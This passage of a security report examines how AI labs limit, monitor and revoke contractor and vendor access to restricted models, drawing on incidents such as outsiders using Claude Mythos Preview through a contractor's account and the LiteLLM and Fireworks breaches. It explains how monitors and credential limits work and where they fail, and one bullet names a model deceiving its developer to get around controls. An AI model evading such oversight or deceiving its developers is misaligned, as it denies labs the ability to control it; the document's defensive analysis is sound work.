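If ten contractors share an account, the lab's records show one user, and the lab can't remove one person without changing the password for the other nine. Giving each contractor a separate account solves both problems. Contractors can still lend their access, but if each account requires a hardware key, they have to lend the device, log in for a friend or type in the friend's prompts. All of these take more effort than sending a password, and the lab's records will show whose account was used.

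A lab can also keep the model off contractors' computers by giving them an isolated workspace, usually a remote desktop that the lab controls. Files and API keys stay on the lab's machines, and the lab can block downloads, copying and other internet connections. Malware on a contractor's home computer then could not copy the keys, though it might still capture the workspace login or take screenshots. Each project should have its own workspace, since an intruder in a shared one could move between projects.

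### Sending suppliers less data

Giving a supplier less data reduces what a breach can expose. The separate cloud environment that Uber built for Fireworks limited access to Uber's other systems but did not protect the images of driving licences stored in it, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*. Oversight Institute suggests asking whether a supplier needs the original images or only certain details from them, and whether it has to keep the images after processing.

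The public doesn't know why Fireworks needed the images. If it was training a model to read licences, it probably needed many of them. Prompt deletion could still have helped. If the files of the 149,346 affected people had arrived evenly over a year, and Uber had deleted each file after a week, a thief would have found files on about 2,900 people at any one time. The files may have arrived over a much shorter period, in which case weekly deletion would have protected fewer people.

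AI labs can also withhold details that their data suppliers don't need. A contractor can score answers from "model 7" without knowing the model's internal name. Random labels might have made it harder for the Discord group to guess where to find Mythos.

### The limits applied to four breaches

| Case | What limits would probably have stopped | What they would not have stopped | What remains unknown |
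|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos contractor | Use of Mythos by a worker with no assignment to it, if the server had checked the account against the model | An assigned worker typing in friends' prompts | Whether the account was meant to cover Mythos, and how the others used it |
| LiteLLM's publishing token, March | An upload days after the theft, if the token had lasted only minutes | Malicious code publishing from inside the release job | When the attackers copied the token, and whether they could have obtained a new one |
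| Cursor's key at Fireworks | Use of the key from an unfamiliar network, if Cursor had limited its addresses | Reading the same files from inside Fireworks' network | Where the attacker connected from, and when |
| Uber's vendor credentials | Theft of any files that Uber could have deleted or never shared | Reading files that Fireworks still needed, from its own network | Where the intruder connected from, and how much of the data Fireworks needed |

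In the Mythos case, a sender-constrained token would have helped only if the contractor had sent the others a key or session token, and it is still unknown whether that happened. Checking whether the account was allowed to use the model would have worked however they shared the access, provided the contractor wasn't supposed to be using Mythos.

The LiteLLM token is the clearest case for short credential lifetimes. Attackers might adapt by publishing immediately, but they would then have to act inside the victim's system while its job is running, which is harder than acting at a time of their choosing.

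Cursor's key already had a fairly narrow scope. It was read-only, and the exposed traces came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, according to Cursor. An address limit might have stopped the first theft. Even if that limit had failed, removing every credential from the traces would have stopped the later break-ins.

The benefit of tighter limits is least certain for Uber, because Fireworks presumably needed to read at least some of the files and the intruder may have connected from Fireworks' systems.

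### Misuse by approved people and devices

Even a narrowly scoped credential must let its holder do the job. A contractor who scores a model's answers can read them, remember them and photograph the screen. An approved partner can make a harmful request that looks like part of the partner's normal work. Limits on models and usage reduce how much harm a dishonest holder can do, but they can't distinguish honest from dishonest use of the same permission.

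Malware can also act through an approved device. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) reports that any extension installed in Cursor, the code editor, could read the API keys and session tokens stored in the editor. LayerX, the security company that found the flaw, rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. Cursor reportedly replied that users were responsible for deciding what to trust, and it had not fixed the problem by 28 April. Six months later, an attacker distributed a malicious extension through Cursor's marketplace, so the flaw was a realistic way to reach developers' keys.

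Sender-constrained tokens would make those copied credentials useless on another computer, as long as the private key stayed in protected storage. But the malicious extension could send its requests from the developer's computer, so they would come from the right device and network, with valid proofs. Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem for malicious code inside a web application. They see no likely defence at this level except keeping such code out, and their standard does not try to solve the problem. Tying a token to a device still forces the attacker to keep the malware running there, which gives the victim more chance to notice it.

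### Permissions that nobody removes

Permissions tend to grow because adding one fixes an immediate problem, while removing one might break something. An engineer whose program fails may give it access to every storage bucket and never narrow that access. Environments that companies build for particular suppliers can also remain after the projects end.

In January 2021, Wiz studied the permissions that companies had given suppliers in their cloud accounts. It found that suppliers mostly did not need their excess permissions and that customers often did not know they had granted them, according to Security Magazine's *82% of companies give third parties access to all cloud data*. A common example was Amazon's ReadOnlyAccess policy, which a quarter of the suppliers requested by default. It let the supplier read many of the customer's databases and storage buckets, though both sides thought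 it was harmless.

That research is nearly six years old, and Wiz sells software that finds such problems. A newer analysis published by the Cloud Security Alliance found weak identity and access controls in 97% of Amazon cloud accounts, 90% of Azure accounts and 87% of Google Cloud accounts. That category is broad, so the figures don't show how many customers gave suppliers too much access.

The simplest remedy is to make every supplier's permissions expire when the project ends unless someone renews them. Renewal works only if the person responsible checks which permissions the supplier still uses. Otherwise people will reapprove the old permissions, since that is the easiest way to keep everything running.

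### What labs and cloud providers offer in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already use several of these limits in their access programmes for restricted models, including seat caps, phishing-resistant logins and checks on network addresses. Where these rules apply, a copied API key should be much less useful than one copied from an ordinary customer.

These rules protect partners' access, but the Mythos group got in through an evaluator. Anthropic's August practices for outside testers deal mainly with the test itself, but in April the most important limit would have been on which models an evaluator's account could open.

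Cloud storage providers differ widely in how far they let customers restrict a credential. Amazon lets customers limit an S3 key to particular actions, network addresses or private connections. Wiz examined six smaller providers whose storage accepts the same commands as S3. Several of these providers also rent out the specialised chips that AI companies use for training.

| Provider | Can limit a key to reading | Can limit a key to listed addresses | Logs access to individual files |
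|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Yes, for one bucket | Yes | No |
| DigitalOcean | Yes, for one bucket | No | Yes |
| Nebius | Yes, through basic bucket policies | No | Yes |
| Crusoe | No | No | No |
| Lambda Labs | No | No | No |
| Vultr | No | No | No |

None of the six providers offered all three controls. A Cloudflare customer could stop a supplier's key from working on other networks, but would have no log of the individual files an intruder had read. DigitalOcean and Nebius customers could have the log but not the network limit. David's advice to limit every supplier's key to particular networks is good, but most of these providers' customers can't follow it. Cursor met a similar obstacle after its breach and added network limits across its service providers only "where possible".

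The providers' keys are also harder to find after a leak. GitHub's scans for leaked secrets did not cover the six services' storage keys, and keys from Cloudflare, Lambda Labs and Vultr have no recognisable prefix for other scanners to look for. Some familiar commands also behaved unexpectedly. On one service, the command for deleting a bucket's access policy deleted the whole bucket.

Wiz's sample of six providers is small. It left out several large services, including Google Cloud Storage, Backblaze B2 and Wasabi, and one directory lists more than 90 providers (InfoQ, 2026). The results show that a lab should ask which controls a supplier's host supports before requiring a narrow key, though they don't show that labs or their suppliers keep sensitive files in poorly protected storage.

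A company can separate its data even if its host offers only basic controls. At Vultr, each storage project has its own keys, so a customer can create one project for each supplier and put only that supplier's files in it. Each key would still let its holder change and delete files in that project, but not open the customer's other projects. For more sensitive files, the customer may have to choose a different host.

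### Costs for partners and outside testers

Tight limits take work to maintain. A partner with 20 API keys that expire every seven days has to replace keys 1,040 times a year. It will need software to replace them, or it can avoid most of the replacements by switching to tokens for verified workloads. Address lists need updating when servers move. Fett and colleagues note that many organisations have found it too cumbersome to limit tokens to particular services, even though this would stop a compromised service from using those tokens at another service.

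Limits on credentials can make security worse when they delay legitimate work. If it takes two weeks to approve a new user account, an engineer with urgent work may borrow a colleague's. Labs need to replace lost hardware keys and approve legitimate colleagues quickly, or people will have a reason to evade the limits.

Removing data can also make a supplier's work less valuable. Records of coding agents are safer without the output of the programs the agents ran, but a model trained on those records would have no examples of how an agent responds to an error. A company may instead keep the output and work harder to remove credentials from it.

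Narrowly scoped credentials hinder outside testers most because testers need to try things the lab did not expect. A tester with access to only one model can't compare it with the previous version, and a low usage cap could end a long test before the model reaches the difficult part. A lab might also use restrictions to discourage tests that could embarrass it. Limiting the people, devices and networks that can use a tester's account would usually interfere less with the research than limiting the questions the tester may ask. The tester could have broad access to the model from an isolated workspace, with an expiry date that both sides can extend.

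## Detecting misuse and revoking access

When the limits on a credential fail, the harm depends largely on how long an intruder can keep using it. This exposure time has three parts:

E = D + N + R

D is the time from the first unauthorized use until somebody detects it. N is the time the detecting company, often a vendor, then takes to tell whoever can end the access. N is zero if the company can end the access itself. R is the time needed to revoke the credential everywhere, along with anything the intruder obtained through it.

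A breached vendor may have many customers who each have to revoke their own credentials. If the vendor detects the theft after time D, and customer i is warned Nᵢ later and takes a further Rᵢ to revoke its credentials, the incident lasts D + max(Nᵢ + Rᵢ). Suppose a vendor detects a theft after one day and warns its 100 customers three days later. If 99 of them take one day to revoke their keys and the last takes 30, the average exposure is 5.3 days, but the thief has a working key for 34 days.

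### Exposure time in the documented cases

| Case (2026) | First misuse | Detection | Warning to whoever had to act | Access ended | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, according to the group | Unknown; press report on 21 April | Unknown | Unknown | About two weeks or more |
| LiteLLM's malicious March versions | 24 March | After 69 minutes | About 10 minutes later | After 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count | About two and a half hours |
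| Keys stolen by those versions | Unknown | Unknown for most victims | Public warning on 24 March | Unknown; each owner had to revoke its own | Unknown |
| Uber's driver data | 7 October | 6 October, at Fireworks | 9 October | 9 October | Two days |
| Notion's chat transcripts | Unknown | Unknown | 2 November for test data, 6 November for customer data | 3 November | Unknown |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic | Unknown | Partly before Cathedral's report | None needed | "The same day" | Unknown, possibly under a day |

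In Uber's case, the detection came before the theft. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October and Uber had disconnected at once, the intruder would probably have found nothing to read. Fireworks may not have known yet which customers were at risk, but it could have warned all of them as a precaution.

Each company in a chain of vendors adds its own delay before a stolen key is revoked. Notion cut off Fireworks after the first warning and had deleted the data it held there by 4 November, so the intruder had presumably copied the chats by then. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November. Anyone who had pasted an API key into one of those chats therefore learned of the theft at least five days after it happened, and still had to revoke the key.

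It is unclear how quickly Anthropic shut off Cathedral's access. Anthropic's statement, which Tangermann quotes, mentions both its monitoring and Cathedral's report before saying that it shut off the access "the same day". That could mean the day Cathedral got in, the day the monitoring flagged it, or the day of the report.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that victims of LLMjacking can face six-figure charges within hours. A fast response therefore saves them a lot of money, but it may come too late to stop a thief who finishes copying files in the first hour.

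### Signs of misuse

Monitoring systems compare each use of a credential with what its holder normally does. If a contractor who works from Manila on weekdays signs in from Oslo on a Sunday night, both the place and the time are unusual. A sudden jump in requests may mean that the credential has been resold or copied. The content of requests can also reveal theft, for instance when someone uses a company's translation account to ask how to break into a network.

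Honest users sometimes behave unusually, and they greatly outnumber thieves, so most alerts can be false. Suppose a thief is using one of a lab's 5,000 seats, and each day an alert catches 80% of thieves but also flags 1% of honest users. It will flag about 50 honest users a day, and only 1.6% of alerts will be real. If the lab investigates only accounts that set off two such alerts on the same day, and the alerts are independent, it will flag about one honest user every two days and still catch 64% of thieves. More than half of these double alerts will be real. In practice the alerts are not fully independent, because a travelling employee changes both location and working hours.

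Some misuse looks ordinary. The Mythos group asked for simple websites, and the intruder in Uber's environment used the supplier's credentials. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder also used credentials from Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter its customers' Amazon cloud accounts. The customers had created roles, which are sets of permissions, that Qubole's account could use. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how the intruder used these roles to collect secrets and read stored files. A customer's logs would show Qubole's account using a role created for it.

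The security company Sentra noticed suspicious activity at several Qubole customers and recognised it as one attack, which a single customer would have found harder to do. Labs, cloud hosts and security companies can also compare activity across many accounts. Anthropic, for example, found distillation campaigns by comparing accounts that looked harmless on their own.

Decoy credentials can catch an intruder whose other behaviour looks normal. A decoy, or honeytoken, resembles a working key but opens nothing and has no legitimate user, so almost any attempt to use it is suspicious. The Qubole intruder tested credentials found during the intrusion and might have tried a decoy among them. But the Mythos group already had a valid account and would have had no reason to try one. To detect that kind of attack, a lab could invent a model name in its usual format and watch for requests to it.

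Companies can also scan for leaked keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.3 million were for AI services, an increase of 81%. Scanning public code misses many leaks. Among the internal leaks GitGuardian recorded, 28% appeared only in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste keys while fixing an urgent problem.

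### Monitoring and zero data retention

A provider can do much of this monitoring without reading prompts. It can detect an unusual location or a jump in usage from a record of the account, time, network address, model and number of requests. To detect suspicious content, it has to examine the text, and to detect such misuse spread over several days, it has to keep the text or a useful summary of it.

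Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, want zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable 5, and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of which may look harmless alone, in the hope that one will work. By default Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

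Customers have good reason to object when a provider keeps their data, since an intruder can steal it. Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to retain no data, according to *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026). Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some anyway. The case also shows that a customer can't rely on such a promise without a way to check it.

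In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. It has three optional parts:

- The customer can store the activity data in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
- The customer can control the encryption keys.
- The customer can choose fully automated review, so that no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

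Anthropic's software examines a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and sends any warning to the customer. The service is free, but the customer pays its cloud host to store and transfer the data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that recent misuse has included the theft of business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards suits this problem well because if someone uses an engineer's key from another country, her employer can quickly check whether she is travelling. But customers now have to review the warnings themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank with a large security team will manage this better than a small software firm.

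The system works less well against misuse by the customer itself. An administrator who secretly resold access might receive the warning and ignore it. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens then, or whether its software can suspend an account without the customer's agreement. The stored prompts are also a new target, because they may contain passwords and keys. They are held in each customer's own account, so one breach at Anthropic would not expose every customer's records, but each customer has to protect its own.

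Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases starting in the fall. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. This is a concession, since Anthropic argues that it can't reliably detect the most sophisticated misuse without storing data. The risk is lower than it would be with Mythos because Fable has stronger safeguards.

OpenAI took a slightly different approach with Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with a few customers in August. The data can stay on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning without the underlying prompts or answers. Warning the lab is more useful when the customer is misusing the model, and warning the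 customer is more useful when someone has stolen its key, so a lab could set up warnings to both.

### How a server rejects a revoked credential

How quickly a company can revoke a credential after detecting misuse depends on how its servers check that credential. For many API keys and session tokens, the server checks a database on every request, so it can refuse the first request after an administrator revokes the credential. There may be a short delay if servers in several places keep temporary copies of the database's answers.

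Other tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the permissions into the token and signs it, roughly like this:

```
account:  contractor-17
may use:  model-7
issued:   09:00
expires:  17:00
signature: SIGNED-BY-THE-LAB
```

The receiving server can check the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer's database is down. But suppose the lab ends the contractor's assignment at 10:00. The signature is still genuine and the token has not expired, so the server will accept it for another seven hours.

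A block list lets a lab revoke a token before it expires, provided every server that accepts the token checks the list. The list can block individual tokens or all tokens issued to an account before a certain time. The lab can delete an entry once the tokens it covers have expired, so the list stays fairly short. In an emergency, the lab can instead replace the key that signs its tokens. This invalidates all existing tokens once every server stops trusting the old key, and every legitimate user must then get a new one. Many companies instead make tokens expire within minutes and accept the short delay before revocation takes effect.

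### Sessions, derived credentials and copies

Changing a password does not necessarily end sessions already opened with it. An intruder may also have used the account to create an API key or connect another product, each of which can have its own credential. Many services issue a long-lived refresh token, which a program exchanges for short-lived access tokens. Revoking the refresh token stops the exchange, but the latest access token may keep working until it expires.

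Cloud roles have a similar weakness. When an account takes on a role in Amazon Web Services, it receives temporary credentials that can keep working after the key used to request them is disabled. Qubole could disable a stolen key for all its customers at once, but each customer also had to end any open sessions in its own account. A customer that left the role in place would still trust Qubole's account if someone stole Qubole's credentials again.

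Copies of the same credential are simpler, because revoking it on the server disables all of them, including any that legitimate programs still use.

A lab needs an inventory of the credentials it has issued that records who holds each one, what it gives access to, which programs depend on it, what other credentials it can create, and who can revoke it. Vendors make this inventory harder to maintain. GitGuardian linked 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers at 13 consulting firms, and noted that it is often hard to tell which client a leaked secret belongs to.

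Lists of suppliers need similar detail. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October, and had added three more by 3 November. The incident at one of those three, Nvidia's Brev, lasted from 4 to 20 October. For each platform, a lab without an inventory would have had to ask its engineers and vendors whether anyone had stored a key there.

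An inaccurate inventory can also be disruptive. The search software company Lucidworks (2026) reported that a routine cleanup job had wrongly marked active integrations for deletion from 5 August. The job invalidated credentials that programs were still using, and staff switched it off two days later. After an incident like that, engineers may reasonably hesitate to revoke a key whose purpose they don't know.

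### Aqua Security's incomplete rotation

According to GitGuardian's *Trivy's March Supply Chain Attack Shows Where Secret Exposure Hurts Most*, attackers stole a token from Aqua Security's scanner Trivy and used it to publish a malicious extension for a code editor, so Aqua rotated its credentials on 1 March 2026.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and left the attackers with working credentials. The official vulnerability record, which Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* reproduces, adds a second possible explanation. Aqua revoked the credentials over a few days, during which the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the replacements for the others.

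A company that replaces its keys one at a time can leave a thief with working ones. Suppose it has three keys, A, B and C, and B can read the place where all three are stored. Staff replace A on Monday, C on Tuesday and B on Wednesday. On Tuesday evening, a thief with the old B reads the new A and C, which still work after B is replaced. To avoid this, the company has to cut off all the old keys before it stores any new ones, which may mean stopping its systems for a while.

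Either explanation makes the failed rotation a cause of the attack on 19 March, which led to the LiteLLM compromise. The UAE Cyber Security Council also blames the failed rotation, but such advisories probably rely on Aqua's account, so they add little independent evidence. The main alternative, a completely new break-in, is less likely because Aqua, working with an outside incident response firm, found that the attackers still had access. Aqua also had little reason to invent a mistake of its own. Its timeline does not name the credential that survived the rotation.

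Aqua's second attempt at containment was also incomplete. Aqua reports that it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, three hours after the attack began, but altered versions of the component trivy-action remained available until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. They had tried to steal more credentials through Trivy's automated jobs on 19 March. This might explain how they returned, but Aqua had not confirmed that these thefts succeeded.

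Aqua knew about the first theft by 1 March, but the attackers still had access three weeks later, so most of the exposure time came from the delay in revoking access. Aqua's customers also depended on how quickly it explained the attack. On 22 March, Aqua told users to replace every secret that the malicious versions could have reached. The attackers used LiteLLM's publishing token two days later. The blogger Robert notes that a usefully detailed account took 13 days.

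### How long leaked secrets keep working

Slow revocation is common. GitGuardian regularly retests secrets that it found in public code and confirmed as working at the time. Many still worked in 2026:

| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

About a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working within roughly a year, yet the share still working was only 13 percentage points lower for the 2022 secrets than for the 2025 ones. Owners apparently either revoke a leaked secret fairly early or leave it for years. Nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets still worked in January 2025, and about one in twelve of those stopped working over the next year. At that rate, it would take about eight years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

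GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. The sample leaves out any secret that its owner revoked before GitGuardian could test it, and some of the secrets it includes may belong to abandoned hobby projects with nothing worth stealing. The figures don't measure how quickly an AI lab would revoke a key to a restricted model. They are still good evidence that a leaked key does not usually stop working by itself, and the retests are more informative than a survey asking companies how fast they respond.

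GitGuardian attributes the delay in revoking leaked credentials mainly to the fear of breaking something, since a company may have copied one key into several build systems and shared it with vendors. Some companies hide the leak without revoking the credential. In a separate scan, GitGuardian found thousands of servers that exposed private code or software images to the public. About 18% of the image servers became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the credentials on them still worked.

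### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking a credential prevents its further use but does not recover what an intruder has already taken, such as drivers' details, model weights or answers for training a rival model.

A lab can sometimes make stolen material less useful. If an intruder has used a restricted model to find software flaws, the lab can tell the software's makers which flaws the model described, so that they can fix them before the intruder exploits them. This requires a record of the model's answers, which may not exist under zero data retention. Investigators would then have to guess what the intruder learned. Leaked internal names are easier to handle, because a lab can rename its unreleased models.

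An intruder can use a back door to return after the company has revoked every stolen credential. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, revoking the reusable network key would have kept more machines from joining the network, but staff still had to remove the 181 that had already joined.

The malicious version of Trivy left the same kind of background program on developers' computers as the LiteLLM malware. On 20 March the attackers' server was sending this program only a link to a music video, but by 22 March it was sending working malware. A developer who replaced every password and key on 21 March, but left the background program running, could have lost the new ones to the attackers the next day. Such a machine needs cleaning, or preferably rebuilding from a trusted copy, before its owner puts new credentials on it.

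## Vendor audits, contracts and reporting laws

A lab can't clean a vendor's infected laptops or monitor the vendor's network, so it depends on the vendor to do both. Labs use audits to check whether a vendor takes security seriously, and contracts to hold it to specific duties. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, and the European Union's code of practice covers incident reporting too. None of the three state laws would have required a report of the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview, and the EU code probably would not have either.

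### What a SOC 2 audit examines

SOC 2 is a security audit that American companies commonly ask their software suppliers to undergo. An accounting firm conducts it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the supplier can add topics such as privacy and confidentiality. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the supplier's controls were well designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

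The supplier chooses which systems the audit covers and writes its own controls to meet the criteria. For example, it might promise to review everyone's access each quarter and to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. The auditor then checks records of some of those reviews and departures. The report can leave out companies the supplier relies on, such as its cloud host, even though a supplier can lose customer data through them, as Fireworks did through a host.

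An audit of this kind can easily miss a dangerous credential. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 credentials, and five of them give far more access than they should. If the auditor picks 25 at random, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes none of the five. Even if it includes one, the auditor usually checks whether somebody approved the access, and somebody may well have approved access that was too broad.

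A good SOC 2 report is evidence that a company reviews access regularly, but it doesn't show what a particular key can reach. To learn that, the lab has to look up the key's permissions and check what other credentials are stored in the places the key opens. The report also describes a past period, so it can't cover a key the vendor created last week.

### The dispute over Delve and LiteLLM

LiteLLM had security certifications when attackers compromised its package on 24 March 2026. It had twice used Delve, a startup that automates much of the certification process. Digital Today cited a 30 March TechCrunch report that LiteLLM was leaving Delve and would seek certification again through another company.

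A whistleblower using the name DeepDelver had already accused Delve of faking evidence for audits, and offered a video and Slack messages as proof, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*. Delve's accusers also say it used auditors who "rubber-stamped their reports", in the words of TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. Delve's founder denied the allegations and offered all customers free retesting and new audits.

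Delve advertises "compliance in days", with 10 to 15 hours of setup and an audit of one to three weeks. This speed is not evidence of fraud, since it could fit a Type 1 report, but a Type 2 report normally needs months of records before the auditor can finish.

If the allegations are true, LiteLLM's customers may have relied on certificates backed by little real auditing. But an honest audit would probably not have prevented the March attack. The attackers got in through a vulnerability scanner, and an auditor would normally count the use of a scanner in LiteLLM's favour. An unusually thorough auditor might have noticed that the scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing token.

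LiteLLM then hired Vanta, another compliance company, to help it renew its SOC 2 Type 2 report and its certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Dholakia wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was also looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says the new SOC 2 report is finished but doesn't give the period the report covers. If that period includes any time between 27 May and 10 October, LiteLLM could have passed the audit while its leaked master key still worked.

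### What a contract can require

Contracts can cover the specific access that an audit misses. Prompt notice of a breach is probably the most useful term, but its value depends on the deadline. Fireworks' three-day delay in warning Uber might have satisfied a 72-hour clause. A 24-hour clause would have given Uber a better chance of protecting its files, provided the deadline ran from when Fireworks first suspected a breach, not from when it confirmed one. If a vendor and its subcontractor each have 72 hours to give notice, the lab may not hear about a breach at the subcontractor for six days.

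A lab can also require the vendor to log every use of its models and send the lab the logs in real time. This would have helped OpenAI, which had to rely on Irregular's investigation to find out what its model had done. If the vendor uses subcontractors, the lab can demand a list of everyone with access, the right to refuse any of them, and the same security terms for every subcontractor.

Customers can't easily check whether a vendor has complied with a deletion clause, as Notion learned from Fireworks. A customer with the right to inspect the vendor's systems can find leftover data before an intruder does, although a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get that right. The contract should also let the lab cut off access immediately without owing the vendor anything, so that staff don't hesitate in an emergency.

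These contract terms do much less once access has leaked. The contractor in the Mythos case may have broken an agreement, but the other people in the Discord group had presumably never signed one. Ending the contract or suing the vendor won't recover an answer that a stranger has already copied. Damages may not cover the loss either. If a $500,000-a-year contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the vendor owes at most $500,000, however valuable the stolen material was.

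Heavy penalties can discourage a vendor from reporting a breach. Varian's due care standard would avoid this if prompt notice counted as part of due care.

### How standards and lab policies treat suppliers

General guidance on supply-chain security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-161, advises organisations to keep a list of their suppliers, rank them by the damage a failure could cause, and make them pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells developers to carry out due diligence on outside providers. This guidance is sound, but it leaves each lab to decide what to demand of an evaluator who queries an unreleased model.

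More specific guidance exists for model weights. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels, based on the attackers that a lab at each level should be able to stop. They run from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. This became a common scale. Google DeepMind has linked its own security levels to RAND's, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names RAND's report as guidance that developers can use to justify their security. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

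Developers who sign the EU code must protect their models against several kinds of attacker, including an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and "no pre-existing access to the target organisation". The Mythos group needed far less skill and money because one member already had access. The code treats people with access separately, as insider threats, but defines these threats as hostile operations or accidental leaks of the model. A contractor who lets curious friends use an account may not fit either definition.

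Most of the code's detailed security measures protect weights, through encryption, a register of every copy, and background checks on contractors who might get access to them. A few, such as multi-factor authentication and restrictions on account sharing, would also help against misuse of accounts. Developers must also check at least every six months who has access to unreleased weights through software interfaces. The code doesn't make clear whether this check covers people who can only send prompts.

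The labs' own safety frameworks have a similar emphasis. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all called for stronger protection of weights as models became more dangerous. Anthropic's covered outsiders in the most detail. It required the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the policy's standards, and allowed trusted users to have versions with fewer safeguards if vetting, access controls and monitoring compensated. OpenAI's framework listed limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard. Google DeepMind's security levels mainly addressed theft of weights.

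The labs set out their detailed rules on accounts and keys in their access programmes for partners. An evaluator such as the vendor in the Mythos case may have separate, unpublished terms.

### Four reporting regimes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any critical safety incident, which means one of four things:

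- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

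New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition but set shorter deadlines. All three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start | Would it cover the Mythos case? |
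|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after it determines or has good reason to believe that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
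| EU code of practice | Developer that signed the code, to the EU's AI Office | Five days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 | Probably not, but unclear |

The Illinois bill applies its 2028 start date only to the published safety framework and the audit, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the whole act takes effect. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028.

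### The Mythos case under the state laws

The Discord group sent prompts to Mythos, and nobody has reported that the group copied the weights or that anyone was hurt. The law most naturally refers to the stored numbers themselves, although a lawyer could argue that querying a model is a form of access to its weights, since the server uses them to produce each answer. That argument would make no difference here, because the law also requires the access to result in death or bodily injury.

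Of the three laws, only California's was in force in April. It defines a reportable incident so narrowly that a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's complete weights until somebody was hurt. By then, the authorities would have lost time they could have used to warn likely targets.

Earlier drafts were broader. National Law Review describes a 2025 version of the RAISE Act that counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Mythos case might have met that test, although the group called its use harmless. New York dropped this category from the final act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The group got in less than two weeks later. California also narrowed its bill, limiting some categories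 to incidents "that actually result in harm", in the words of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

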